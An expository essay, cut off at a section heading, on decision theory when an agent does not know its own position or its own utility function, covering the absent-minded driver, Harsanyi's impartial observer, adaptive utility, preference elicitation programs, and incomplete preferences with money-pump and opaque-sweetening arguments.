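# Choosing under self-locating ignorance and under uncertainty about one's own utility function

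## What expected utility theory takes for granted

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The agent assigns each possible outcome a numerical utility and a probability, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The textbook version also rests on the usually unstated assumptions that the agent knows its own position in the world and that it has a single utility function it could write down. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and mathematicians have studied what happens when either assumption fails.

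The first example is a driver heading home late at night on a highway where all the exits look alike. He needs the second exit. He knows the road, but he also knows that he is absentminded and that when he reaches an exit, he will not remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) attached payoffs to the exits and derived a paradox from them in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The driver's problem is self-locating ignorance, or anthropic ignorance, which means not knowing where, when or which agent you are, even if you know what the world as a whole is like.

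In the second case, a woman of twenty-five has three job offers. She knows in detail what each job involves, but she does not know whether at forty she will care mainly about her profession or about living near her family, and her choice now will bind her then. She faces utility uncertainty, which means that she has several candidate utility functions and does not know which is her own, or which is the right one.

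### Lotteries, credences and the formula

In decision theory, a lottery is any option that leads to one of several outcomes, each with some probability, whether or not it involves gambling. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, an introductory essay, calls these options "prospects" and gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. For someone who thinks sun and rain are equally likely, taking the umbrella means staying dry for certain, and leaving it at home means an even chance of getting wet. These probabilities are credences, the agent's own degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

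If a lottery L leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u is the agent's utility function, then the expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose our commuter finds carrying an umbrella a slight nuisance. She assigns utility 10 to arriving dry with free hands, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella, and 0 to arriving wet. If her credence in rain is 1/2, taking the umbrella has expected utility 8 and leaving it has expected utility ½·10 + ½·0 = 5, so she takes it. She would leave it at home if her credence in rain fell below 0.2.

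The numbers come from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as she does. Roughly, she must be able to rank any two lotteries, and her rankings must not form a circle. A small enough chance of a terrible outcome must not outweigh a definite gain elsewhere. And if she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The 8 in the example therefore means that the commuter is indifferent between having the umbrella for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

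### Zero and unit

Those preferences do not determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale, which are matters of convention, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying each of the commuter's utilities by 3 and adding 7 gives the three outcomes scores of 37, 31 and 7. The umbrella is now worth 31 and travelling light 22, so their order is unchanged. The umbrella is also still 80 per cent of the way from worst to best, since it scores 24 more than the worst outcome and the best scores 30 more. If u represents a person's preferences among lotteries, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does so through the same formula.

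Differences in utility are meaningful within one person, and *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) explains how to infer them from her choices. Saying that a move from A to A′ adds more utility for her than a move from B to B′ means that she would prefer an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. Such choices can't show how a difference on her utility scale compares with one on someone else's scale, or on another scale that might turn out to be hers.

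The woman with the job offers faces this problem. We can call her two candidate utility functions Career and Family, and assume that each can rank the jobs, and lotteries over them, on its own.

| Job | Career | Family | Career + Family | Career + 5 × Family | Career + 100 × Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post abroad | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Post two hours away | 6 | 3 | 9 | **21** | 306 |
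| Job in her home town | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | **400** |

The last three columns use the same preferences, since multiplying Family by 5 or by 100 doesn't change how that function ranks the options. Yet each of the three jobs has the highest total in one of those columns. The total of two utility functions therefore has no meaning until somebody chooses a common unit. Weighting the functions by her credences doesn't solve this. Even if she is 90 per cent confident in Career, multiplying Family by 100 still puts the job in her home town on top.

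The zero point is less troublesome. Adding 50 to every Family score raises every total by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. This is why Harsanyi holds that a theory which adds up utilities needs comparable units but not comparable zeros. But this works only if the weights are the same for every option. If moving abroad would make her more likely to care about her career, adding 50 to every Career score would favour the post abroad, so the choice of zero could change the ranking.

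### Not knowing where one is

The driver's problem lies in a different part of the formula. Ordinary uncertainty is about what the world is like. A walker with an old map may wonder whether a bridge still stands, and she could find out from a newer map. But suppose she has a perfect map of the forest, which shows two identical clearings, and she is standing in one of them. She knows everything about the forest but not which clearing she is in, and adding detail to the map would not help her find out.

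The expected utility formula attaches probabilities to ways the world might be, so it has no obvious place for self-locating ignorance. If the driver has firmly decided to go straight on at every exit, he can be sure of his whole journey, in which he will pass the first exit and then the second. At each exit, however, he still has to form some view on whether it is the second. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) observes that in such cases probabilities may change without new information, which an agent who always knows where she is would have no reason to allow.

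Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this can happen without forgetting, since a driver might remember every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that he has reached the seventeenth.

### Information sets and policies

Game theorists use information sets to describe what an agent can tell apart. An information set is a collection of decision points that look the same to the agent. When he reaches one of these points, he knows which set he is in but not which point he has reached.

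A man passes his medicine cabinet twice every morning and can never tell whether he is on the first pass or the second, so both passes belong to one information set. He benefits only from taking exactly one pill, so a morning scores 1 if he does and 0 if he takes none or two. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do, possibly at random, in every situation the agent can tell apart. His two passes count as one situation, so his policy is a single number p, the probability of taking a pill at each pass. Always taking a pill and never taking one both score 0. He takes exactly one pill with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, where it equals ½. The ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected score when judged before the problem starts, is therefore to toss a coin at each pass.

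The timing of the coin toss matters. If he tossed once on waking and let the coin decide between "always" and "never" for the whole morning, he would score 0 every day. The game theorist John Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising on the spot has this advantage only when the agent is forgetful in a particular way. Piccione and Rubinstein, who reproduce the proof, call this absentmindedness, meaning that the agent cannot distinguish two decision points on the same course of events and so does not know whether he has already faced this decision. Without absentmindedness, some policy with no coin tossing does at least as well as every policy with it, at least for an agent who has no opponent.

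### Kuhn's players and Isbell's organisation

Harold Kuhn had already drawn the general distinction in a 1953 paper on games represented as branching trees, where he separated games with perfect recall from games with imperfect recall. A player has perfect recall if at every move she remembers what she did, and what she knew, at each of her earlier moves. She has imperfect recall if at any move she has forgotten some of this.

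Kuhn wanted the distinction because a player can randomise in two ways. She can draw one complete plan at random before the game and follow it (a mixed strategy), or draw afresh at each information set (a behaviour strategy). He proved that under perfect recall, whatever she can achieve with the first method she can also achieve with the second. Thompson (1952) proved the converse, that the equivalence fails without perfect recall, in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*. This RAND Corporation memorandum used Kuhn's definition but circulated before his 1953 paper.

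Thompson's first reason for caring about this concerned teams more than memory. He suggested that a "player" might be a team whose members could neither agree on a common plan between rounds nor communicate properly during them. For example, an intruder will try one of two gates, and two guards can stop him only if both are standing at it. If they choose a gate by tossing one coin together beforehand, they stop him half the time whichever gate he tries. If each has to toss his own coin, they stop him a quarter of the time. Regarded as one player, the guards have imperfect recall, because the guard who moves second does not know what the first has done.

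Kuhn's framework did not cover the driver or the man with the pills. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) note in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* that Kuhn did not allow two moves in the same information set to lie on the same play of the game, and absentmindedness breaks that rule. They also note that Kuhn spoke of "agents", one for each information set, but made little use of them.

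In Isbell's interpretation, as Piccione and Rubinstein summarise it, the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation's policy is the full set of instructions it gives them. An agent may not know what has already happened, either because the instructions must be kept simple or because the agents cannot easily communicate. No agent has forgotten anything, but the organisation faces the same decision problem as a single forgetful person. This interpretation also changes the question "when is it?" into "which of us am I?", so a theory of the absentminded driver becomes a theory of agents who do not know which of them they are.

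It is fairly clear that head office should write the instructions that are best when judged in advance. It is harder to say what an agent in the field should do if she reasons for herself.

### Two ways to judge an act, and one test

An agent who knows that others like her are reasoning in the same way has to decide what her own choice implies about theirs. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ on this. Under CDT, she should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Under EDT, she should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it reveals about the choices of identical agents.

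Two exact copies of a person are in separate rooms. Each can keep £1 or give it up, in which case the other copy receives £3, and each cares only about her own money. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the pound, because keeping it leaves her £1 better off whatever the other copy does. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) gives it up, because her copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so she expects £3 if she gives and £1 if she keeps. Two followers of EDT therefore end up with £3 each, compared with £1 each for two followers of CDT. A defender of CDT will answer that neither copy's choice caused the other's.

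Philosophers more often argue the point through Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's choice is correlated with a prediction of it. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. On the evidential calculation, taking only the second box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. On the causal calculation, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking only the second, because the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

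Much of the later argument about self-locating credences uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. She should think £60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, and also for one that pays £100 if it does not. If she buys both, she pays £120 and collects £100 whatever the weather. The usual conclusion is that her credences are at fault. This conclusion is harder to draw about an agent who does not know her place in the world, because whether she accepts a bet may depend on how she judges acts as well as on what she believes.

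### Harsanyi's impartial observer

While Kuhn and Isbell were working on forgetful players, Harsanyi used ignorance of one's own position to find out what is good for a society. *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes his 1953 and 1955 papers as going against a prevailing welfare economics that had no place for uncertainty. The 1953 paper sketches the argument in only a few lines.

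Suppose an observer must rank the possible states of a society of n people, and to be impartial she must choose as if she did not know which person she will be. Harsanyi took this to mean choosing as if she had an equal chance of being each person. The economist William Vickrey had made a similar proposal in 1945, and Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, explains how the two differ. Vickrey's observer does not know what income she will have, but she keeps her own tastes. Harsanyi added in a 1955 footnote that the observer must also take on the other person's "subjective attitudes and tastes", so that she judges a devout villager's life as the villager would.

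The average now follows from the expected utility formula. A social state x is, for the observer, a lottery that makes her person 1 in x, or person 2 in x, and so on, each with probability 1/n. If uⱼ(x) is the utility of x to person j, the value of the lottery is

W(x) = (1/n)u₁(x) + (1/n)u₂(x) + … + (1/n)uₙ(x),

which is the average utility in the society. As long as the number of people stays the same, ranking by the average and ranking by the sum come to the same thing, and the observer is a utilitarian. Harsanyi held that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates", in a passage that the forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* reproduces.

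The observer is an early case that combines the problems of the two characters introduced at the start. She does not know which position she occupies, like the driver, or which utility function will be hers, like the woman with the job offers. Vickrey's observer is ignorant only of her position, so his argument never has to combine different utility functions. But it has to assume that everybody has the same attitude to risk, which Mongin finds hard to accept.

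Harsanyi's claim about additional postulates was too strong. Mongin counts three assumptions beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The first is that the observer has an equal chance of being each person. The step from "I have no idea who I will be" to "each is equally likely" has long been disputed. The second is that when the observer imagines being a given person, she ranks any two states as that person would. The third is that all observers agree on comparisons across people, such as whether it is better to be a rich man with expensive tastes or a poor man with cheap ones. Mongin sees nothing to guarantee this agreement. In his example, a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker would each rather be the other. Without agreement, each observer arrives at her own average.

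Another problem is that the weights in Harsanyi's formula are equal only relative to a scale that his argument does not supply. Suppose the Career and Family columns belong to two citizens instead of one undecided woman, and the three rows are three states of their society. The observer's averages are 5, 4.5 and 2, so the first state wins. Multiplying the second citizen's utilities by 5 misrepresents none of that citizen's preferences, but it changes the averages to 5, 10.5 and 10, so the second state wins. As Mongin points out, rescaling people's utilities by different factors satisfies all the assumptions and amounts to giving them weights other than 1/n. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that preferences alone give no reason to measure how well a person's life goes by von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities rather than by some curved transformation of them.

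*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) opens by conceding that the older view of welfare, as a sum of utilities that anyone could measure and compare by intuition, had not survived its critics. Harsanyi argues that people's utilities differ because their upbringing, education and genetic make-up differ, and that a single set of psychological laws connects these causes to the satisfaction a person gets from a given position. If we knew the laws, we could put everybody on one scale. In the later dictionary entry, he admits that we know them very badly and will make mistakes, above all about people from other cultures, but insists that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. He allows that comparison may fail altogether in one sort of case. If a very esoteric abstract art does not move him, he might never find out whether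 its admirers enjoy it greatly or deceive themselves.

This reply is reasonable for two actual people with ordinary pleasures and troubles, although it offers only the prospect of a common scale, not the scale itself. It helps much less with a person torn between two views of what matters, because her rival utility functions do not belong to two people whose satisfactions a psychologist might compare. Later writers on this problem looked instead to fixed rules, or to a bargain between the candidate utility functions, to set the scale.

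## Treating one's own utility function as unknown, 1962 to 2006

People are often unsure whether they will like something because they have not tried it. Herbert Simon wrote in 1955 that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, asks why an agent who already knew her utilities would test drive a car, or why companies would give her free samples.

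### Learning by trying

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory for the uncertain taster in a paper that appeared in 1975 and again in 1979. They called it adaptive utility. The agent's utility function contains an unknown parameter θ, and she has credences over its possible values. After each experience she compares the utility she got with the utility she expected, and updates those credences by Bayes' rule. Houlding, who calls θ the agent's "state of mind", defines the adaptive utility of an outcome x as its average over the candidates:

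au(x) = P(θ₁)u(x|θ₁) + … + P(θₙ)u(x|θₙ).

Suppose a diner has never eaten fish. She thinks it equally likely that a fish dinner is worth 10 to her or 0, and she knows that steak is worth 6. Fish has an adaptive utility of 5, so she should order steak if she will eat at this restaurant only once. But if she is coming back tomorrow and orders fish tonight, she can order it again if she liked it and switch to steak if she didn't, so tomorrow's dinner is worth ½·10 + ½·6 = 8 on average. Fish tonight therefore gives an expected total of 13, compared with 12 for steak on both nights, so she should order fish tonight even though she expects to enjoy it less than steak.

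Houlding points out that uncertainty about one's tastes matters only in a sequence of decisions like this. In a single decision, the agent does whatever an ordinary agent with the average utilities would do. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration as an investment that yields information. The investment is not always worthwhile. If the diner cares less than half as much about tomorrow's dinner as about tonight's, she should stay with steak.

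There is some evidence that shoppers behave this way. Houlding reports a study in which Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane compared two models of how 3,000 American households bought laundry detergent over three years. In the first, households bought whatever looked best at the time. In the second, they also tried unfamiliar brands to learn about them. The second model fitted the purchases only slightly better.

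Cyert and DeGroot also suggested that people might be learning their preferences as they choose in the Allais paradox, where many people choose between two pairs of lotteries in a way that no single utility function allows. Houlding doubts this, because people would have to learn their tastes just from being offered the lotteries. He is also unconvinced by their account of fashions, which he thinks come from changes in what people like rather than in what they believe they like. The woman with the job offers may face either kind of change. She might discover at forty that she had always cared most about her family, or she might come to care about it only then.

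### Keeping options open

The diner could also deal with her uncertainty by postponing the choice. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. To someone who knows her tastes, a menu is worth as much as its best item. Kreps allowed for someone who always likes a menu at least as much as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either alone.

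Suppose that just before she orders, the diner will find out whether she likes fish. If she must commit to a dish now, her best choice is steak, which is worth 6. If she books a restaurant that serves both, she will order fish when it is worth 10 and steak when fish is worth 0, which gives her 8 on average. She should therefore be willing to give up anything less than 2 units of utility to keep both options.

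Flexibility of this kind can never have negative value. Whatever θ turns out to be, the best item on the menu is at least as good as any particular item y:

max over x of u(x|θ) ≥ u(y|θ).

Taking the average of both sides over θ gives

E[max over x of u(x|θ)] ≥ E[u(y|θ)].

This holds for every y, including the one with the highest average, so the expected maximum is at least as large as the maximum expectation:

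E[max over x of u(x|θ)] ≥ max over x of E[u(x|θ)].

The two sides are equal only if some single item is certain to be among the best. In that case, she loses nothing by committing to it now.

Kreps's theorem runs in the other direction, from behaviour to uncertainty. Suppose a person never minds having extra items on a menu, and an item that adds nothing to one menu also adds nothing to any larger version of that menu. Then her choices among menus fit a formula of the type on the left, as if she were waiting to learn her own tastes.

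However, her choices among menus do not reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. The diner values the fish menu at 5, the steak menu at 6 and the combined menu at 8. A second diner would assign the same three values if she gave a 1/4 chance to a taste on which fish is worth 20 and steak 12, and a 3/4 chance to a taste on which fish is worth 0 and steak 4. Halving a probability and doubling the utilities that go with it leaves every menu's value unchanged. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that the standard models cannot separate tastes from beliefs about tastes, and separates them by letting choices among menus depend on observable states of the world. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, add data on what people later pick from the menu. If both diners predict their own behaviour correctly, the first will order fish from the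 combined menu half the time and the second a quarter of the time.

Gorno and Natenzon's *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* explains the same behaviour without probabilities. It shows that anyone who likes every menu at least as much as any smaller menu drawn from it can be described as an extreme pessimist about her future tastes. So a liking for flexibility is weak evidence that a person averages over possible utility functions.

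The inequality also assumes that she now accepts the tastes she will choose by later. A man on a diet may prefer a restaurant with no dessert menu because he expects to want dessert and does not want to give in. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for this kind of preference for commitment in some circumstances. It also extends the menus to include lotteries and shows that the set of possible later preferences is then essentially unique, which it was not in Kreps's model.

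### Expected expected utility

Computer scientists came to the problem from the outside. A program that advises people has to act on their preferences, and it seldom knows them in full. Boutilier (2003) examined the rule of averaging twice, once over what an action might lead to and once over what the user's utility function might be. He called the result "expected expected utility". If P_d(s) is the probability that decision d leads to outcome s, and P(u) is the credence that u is the right utility function, then

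EEU(d) = Σᵤ P(u) Σₛ P_d(s)u(s).

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so this is the same as

EEU(d) = Σₛ P_d(s)ū(s), where ū(s) = Σᵤ P(u)u(s).

Under the rule, the program calculates the mean utility function, ū, and then maximises ordinary expected utility with ū in place of the unknown u. It can ignore everything else about its uncertainty over u, including how much the candidate utility functions differ, unless it has a chance to learn more before acting. Later philosophers applied the same average to rival moral theories.

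The mean depends on how we scale the candidates, as it did for the woman's Career and Family functions. Boutilier admits that his decisions are sensitive to this, and looks for conditions under which they still make sense. Houlding describes the main condition, which Boutilier calls extremum equivalence. It requires every candidate to have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. We can then give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0 on every candidate, and use lotteries to place every other outcome between them.

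The woman's three job offers fail the condition, because Career ranks the post abroad first and the job in her home town last, while Family ranks them the other way round. Suppose instead that both functions rank a brilliant career in her home town as the best possible outcome and unemployment abroad as the worst. If the post abroad is equal to a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome under Career and a 20 per cent chance under Family, its utility is 0.9 under Career and 0.2 under Family. With equal credence in each function, its mean utility is 0.55.

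This gives her a usable scale, but there seems to be no reason it must be the right one. Two functions can agree about which outcomes are best and worst but disagree about how much better the best is than the worst. In a footnote to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) acknowledges that the averaging needs some such calibration and tells the "disquieted reader" to think of utility as expected money instead, which would work for a shopping program but not for the woman.

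Houlding thinks the condition is stronger than necessary. He compares outcomes under different states of mind directly, by asking about hypothetical gambles over pairs of outcomes and states of mind. The woman would have to say, for instance, whether she would rather be a career-minded person with the post abroad or a family-minded person with the job at home. Harsanyi asked his impartial observer to make a similar comparison. Houlding's method works only if the woman can answer such questions.

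### Choosing which questions to ask

A program that can ask a user about her tastes before advising her has to decide which questions are worth her time. The usual question is a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome, such as having an umbrella, and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Finding the exact lottery odds at which she is indifferent could take hours if repeated for every outcome, and Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, note that people find such questions difficult and often answer inconsistently.

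They therefore treat the user's utility function as a random draw from a population. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, had shown how to estimate the distribution of utility functions in that population from a database of earlier users, even if those users had answered only some of the questions. Using this estimate, the program finds the strategy that is best for the mean utilities, then estimates the user's expected loss from following it instead of the strategy that is best for her. If the expected loss is small enough, the program stops and recommends the strategy. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates on the answer, and repeats the process.

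The value of a question q with possible answers r is

VOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) · max over d of EU(d|r) − max over d of EU(d).

If a friend could tell the diner for certain whether she would like fish, her expected utility would rise from 6 to 8, so the answer is worth 2. Free information is worth having for the same reason that a larger menu is. The off-switch game, a later model of a machine that is unsure what its owner wants, also depends on this.

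Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on decisions about prenatal tests that carry a risk of miscarriage. Doctors had often recommended testing to all women over 35, although women differ greatly in how they regard a miscarriage or the birth of a child with Down's syndrome. The researchers used 51 women's utility functions over 108 outcomes. They estimated the population's distribution of utility functions from four-fifths of the women at a time and tested the questions on the rest.

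With a lenient stopping rule, the program asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and following its advice lowered the women's utility by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter rule, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss was at most 0.015. The questions were also easier than usual, because most of them were well away from the woman's point of indifference. These are good average results for so few questions, but some of the advice was bad, and one woman lost 0.28 under the lenient rule. The sample was so small that the researchers had to treat a woman's utilities for different outcomes as unrelated and assume that they did not change with age.

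A program that looks only one question ahead can miss information that is worth having. Suppose a diner can order steak, which is worth 6 to her, or a stew, which is worth 10 if she likes both the fish and the spice in it and 0 otherwise. She has an independent 1/2 chance of liking each ingredient, so the stew averages 2.5 and she plans to have steak. Learning that she likes either ingredient would raise the stew's average only to 5. Neither answer alone would change her order, so the program asks nothing. But if she learned both, she would order the stew a quarter of the time and average 7.

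Boutilier's 2002 paper deals with this by treating the whole interview as one decision problem. At each step the program either asks another question, which carries a penalty, or makes its final decision, and it values a question partly for the later questions that it makes worthwhile. This is much harder to compute than the one-step method, which itself becomes too slow when there are many products to ask about. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reformulates the one-step method so that recommender systems can use the optimisation methods of modern machine learning.

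### Preferences with gaps

All of this work gives the agent a probability for each candidate utility function. Robert Aumann had assumed less in 1962, when he dropped completeness, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that an agent can rank any two lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that resist such ranking among the four major challenges to expected utility theory.

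Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. Suppose the woman prefers neither the post abroad nor the job in her home town. If she is indifferent, adding £100 to the salary abroad will make her prefer that post. If she still prefers neither after the raise, her preferences have a gap.

Aumann showed that an agent with gaps in her preferences, if she satisfies suitable versions of the other conditions, still has a utility function that gives a higher expected value to whatever she prefers. But the function assigns numbers even to options she cannot rank, so nobody could recover her preferences from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set gives the first a higher expected value. If the functions rank the two differently, she has no preference.

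Truman Bewley and Isaac Levi developed related theories for agents who lack precise probabilities. In Bewley's 1986 theory, the agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions, and she gives up her current position only for an option that has higher expected utility under every one of those probability functions. Levi allowed a set of utility functions as well as a set of probability functions.

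A set of utility functions can describe someone who has a definite utility function but does not know which one it is. It can also describe someone who has no single utility function to discover, because her values do not settle how to weigh career against family. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but some arguments about how to choose apply in only one.

### Four rules for a set of utility functions

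When the functions disagree, the agent still has to choose an option. Suppose there are two functions, u₁ and u₂, and three options. An option's regret under a function is how far its utility falls below that of the best available option, both measured by that function.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Worst score | Regret under u₁ | Regret under u₂ | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
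| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The most permissive rule, which decision theorists call maximality, rejects an option only if every function ranks it below the same alternative. It permits all three options, including C, which u₁ ranks below A but above B, and u₂ ranks below B but above A.

Levi's rule permits only options that are best by some function. It permits A and B but excludes C, which no function ranks first. Levi also counted every weighted average of the functions as a member of the set, but the rule still excludes C, because either A or B scores at least 5 at any weighting. Including the averages would permit a better compromise, such as an option worth 6 by both functions, which is best by neither but beats A and B when the weights are equal.

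Maximin picks the option with the best worst score, and minimax regret picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Both pick C. Their choices differ when a small gain in the worst score requires a large loss under another utility function. If the only options are worth (10, 0) and (1, 1), maximin picks the second, which is worth 1 more by u₂ but 9 less by u₁. Minimax regret picks the first.

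Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice between two others. Without B, A falls short of the best option by at most 4 and C by as much as 6, so the rule picks A. Adding B raises A's greatest regret to 10, and the rule picks C, even though A and C have not changed. The rule is still useful for a program that has no data for estimating probabilities. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, used it to look for the questions that would reduce the greatest possible regret fastest.

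The problem of scale remains even without probabilities. Maximality and Levi's rule give the same answer however we rescale the functions, because they use only each function's ranking of the options. But if we multiply u₂ by 3, minimax regret switches from C to B. If we instead add 20 to every u₂ score, maximin switches from C to A, since the worst scores are now 10, 0 and 4. Minimax regret and maximin, the two rules that pick a single option here, both depend on how the functions compare, which the preferences do not determine.

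All of these verdicts assume that the agent must choose an option without randomizing. If she may toss a coin to decide between A and B, her expected utility is 5 under each function. Every function ranks the coin toss above C, so maximality now rejects C as well, and maximin and minimax regret choose the coin toss.

### The money pump

The main argument against gaps in one's preferences is that other people can exploit them. Suppose the woman holds an offer of the post abroad with a £1,000 signing bonus. She has no preference between this and the job in her home town, so she may agree to swap. She also has no preference between that job and the post abroad without the bonus, so she may agree to swap again. She ends up with the offer she started with, minus £1,000.

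This argument is weaker than the money pump against cyclic preferences. Someone with cyclic preferences strictly prefers each new offer to the last, so he has a reason to make every trade. The woman is only permitted to make her trades, and she could refuse either one without acting against her preferences. Defenders of completeness reply that a theory of rationality is already flawed if it permits a sure loss the agent can foresee.

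She can avoid the loss by remembering what she has given up and never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. After the first swap, she will then refuse the post abroad without the bonus. Her critics object that her choice now depends on the past, since another woman with the same tastes and the same two jobs available, but a different history, could take either. This is a serious objection if a rational choice should depend only on what lies ahead, although people who keep promises or stick to plans violate that principle all the time.

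Bewley's rule of staying put also works. If she moves only to options that every function ranks higher, no series of trades can bring her back to something worse. But she may miss trades that are good only in combination. If one trade gains 6 for Career and loses 3 for Family, and a later trade does the reverse, the pair would leave her 3 better off by both functions. She will refuse each trade unless she can consider them together.

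Philosophers still disagree about how much the argument proves. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks whether advanced AI systems would have to act as expected utility maximisers to avoid such losses. Drawing on a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, he accepts that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, though not for every condition the theory needs. He notes that Elliott Thornley denies that the argument for completeness works for AI systems. Bales suspects it does work as a guide to how such systems would behave, but does not defend this at length.

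### Opaque sweetening

Caspar Hare raised a different difficulty in *Take the Sugar* (2010), which we can adapt to the woman's jobs. A fair coin has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the contract for the post abroad and which contains the one for the job in her home town. She does not know how the coin landed. She then watches somebody add £10 to the left envelope. Must she choose that one?

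It seems she must choose the left envelope. Each envelope gives her an even chance of each job, and the left one also gives her £10. Let a and h be the values of the two jobs under any one of her utility functions, and m the value of the money. The right envelope is worth ½a + ½h and the left one ½a + ½h + m. The left is better under every function in her set, so she would choose it under all four rules.

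But if she opened the envelopes, she would find either the post abroad plus £10 on the left and the job in her home town on the right, or the home-town job plus £10 on the left and the post abroad on the right. In both cases £10 is too little to decide between the jobs, so she would have no preference for the left envelope. It is odd to insist that she must take the left envelope when she already knows that, with more information, she would be free to take either.

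Hare concluded that the woman should take the money. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield disagreed in 2014, arguing that an agent may choose an option if she is certain its outcome will be no worse than the alternative's, where "no worse" includes outcomes she cannot rank. Miriam Schoenfield, in the same year, rejected the principle that an agent must choose the option that every function in her set ranks highest. These answers fit what the woman would think after opening the envelopes. But if agreement among all the functions can't settle even this choice, a set of utility functions is a poor guide to what she should do.

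The case for the right envelope is much weaker if she has a definite utility function but doesn't know which it is. If she opened the envelopes, she would learn which job was in each, but not what she wants. She would still have no ranking, but only because she didn't know her own tastes, and that ignorance gives her no reason to give up a free £10.

In *Share the Sugar*, Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears have since used a related puzzle to argue against gaps altogether. They propose that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The coin toss between A and B violates this seemingly weak principle, because every function ranks the toss above C, but neither A nor B is better than C by both functions. They show that if some outcomes cannot be ranked, the principle conflicts with another modest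 one, which favours a lottery that is clearly better for some people and not worse for anyone. An agent who is merely unsure which of u₁ and u₂ is hers avoids this problem, because A is better than C if her function is u₁, and B is better than C if it is u₂.

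## The absent-minded driver, 1997

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver plans his route home in a bar before he sets out. He needs to take the second exit, and he knows how much he values each of the three possible outcomes. Turning off at the first exit takes him into a disastrous area and is worth 0, turning off at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and passing both leaves him at a motel, which is worth 1.

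The simplest version does not let him randomise. If he plans to exit, he will turn off at the first exit and get 0. If he plans to continue, he will reach the motel and get 1, so he plans to continue. Because this plan takes him past both exits, at each one he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second. Turning off now therefore seems worth ½·0 + ½·4 = 2, twice as much as the motel, so he wants to drop his plan.

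If he acts on this thought, his reasoning goes in a circle. A driver disposed to turn off would have done so at the first exit, so the exit in front of him must be the first, and he should continue after all.

Economists already knew of many plans that people abandon halfway, usually because their tastes change or they learn something. The driver, however, still wants to go home, and he learns nothing by reaching an exit, because he knew in the bar that he would reach one. Two sensible principles conflict here. One is that nobody needs to reconsider the best plan unless something has changed. The other is to do whatever has the highest expected payoff, given one's beliefs at the time.

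### Randomising at the exits

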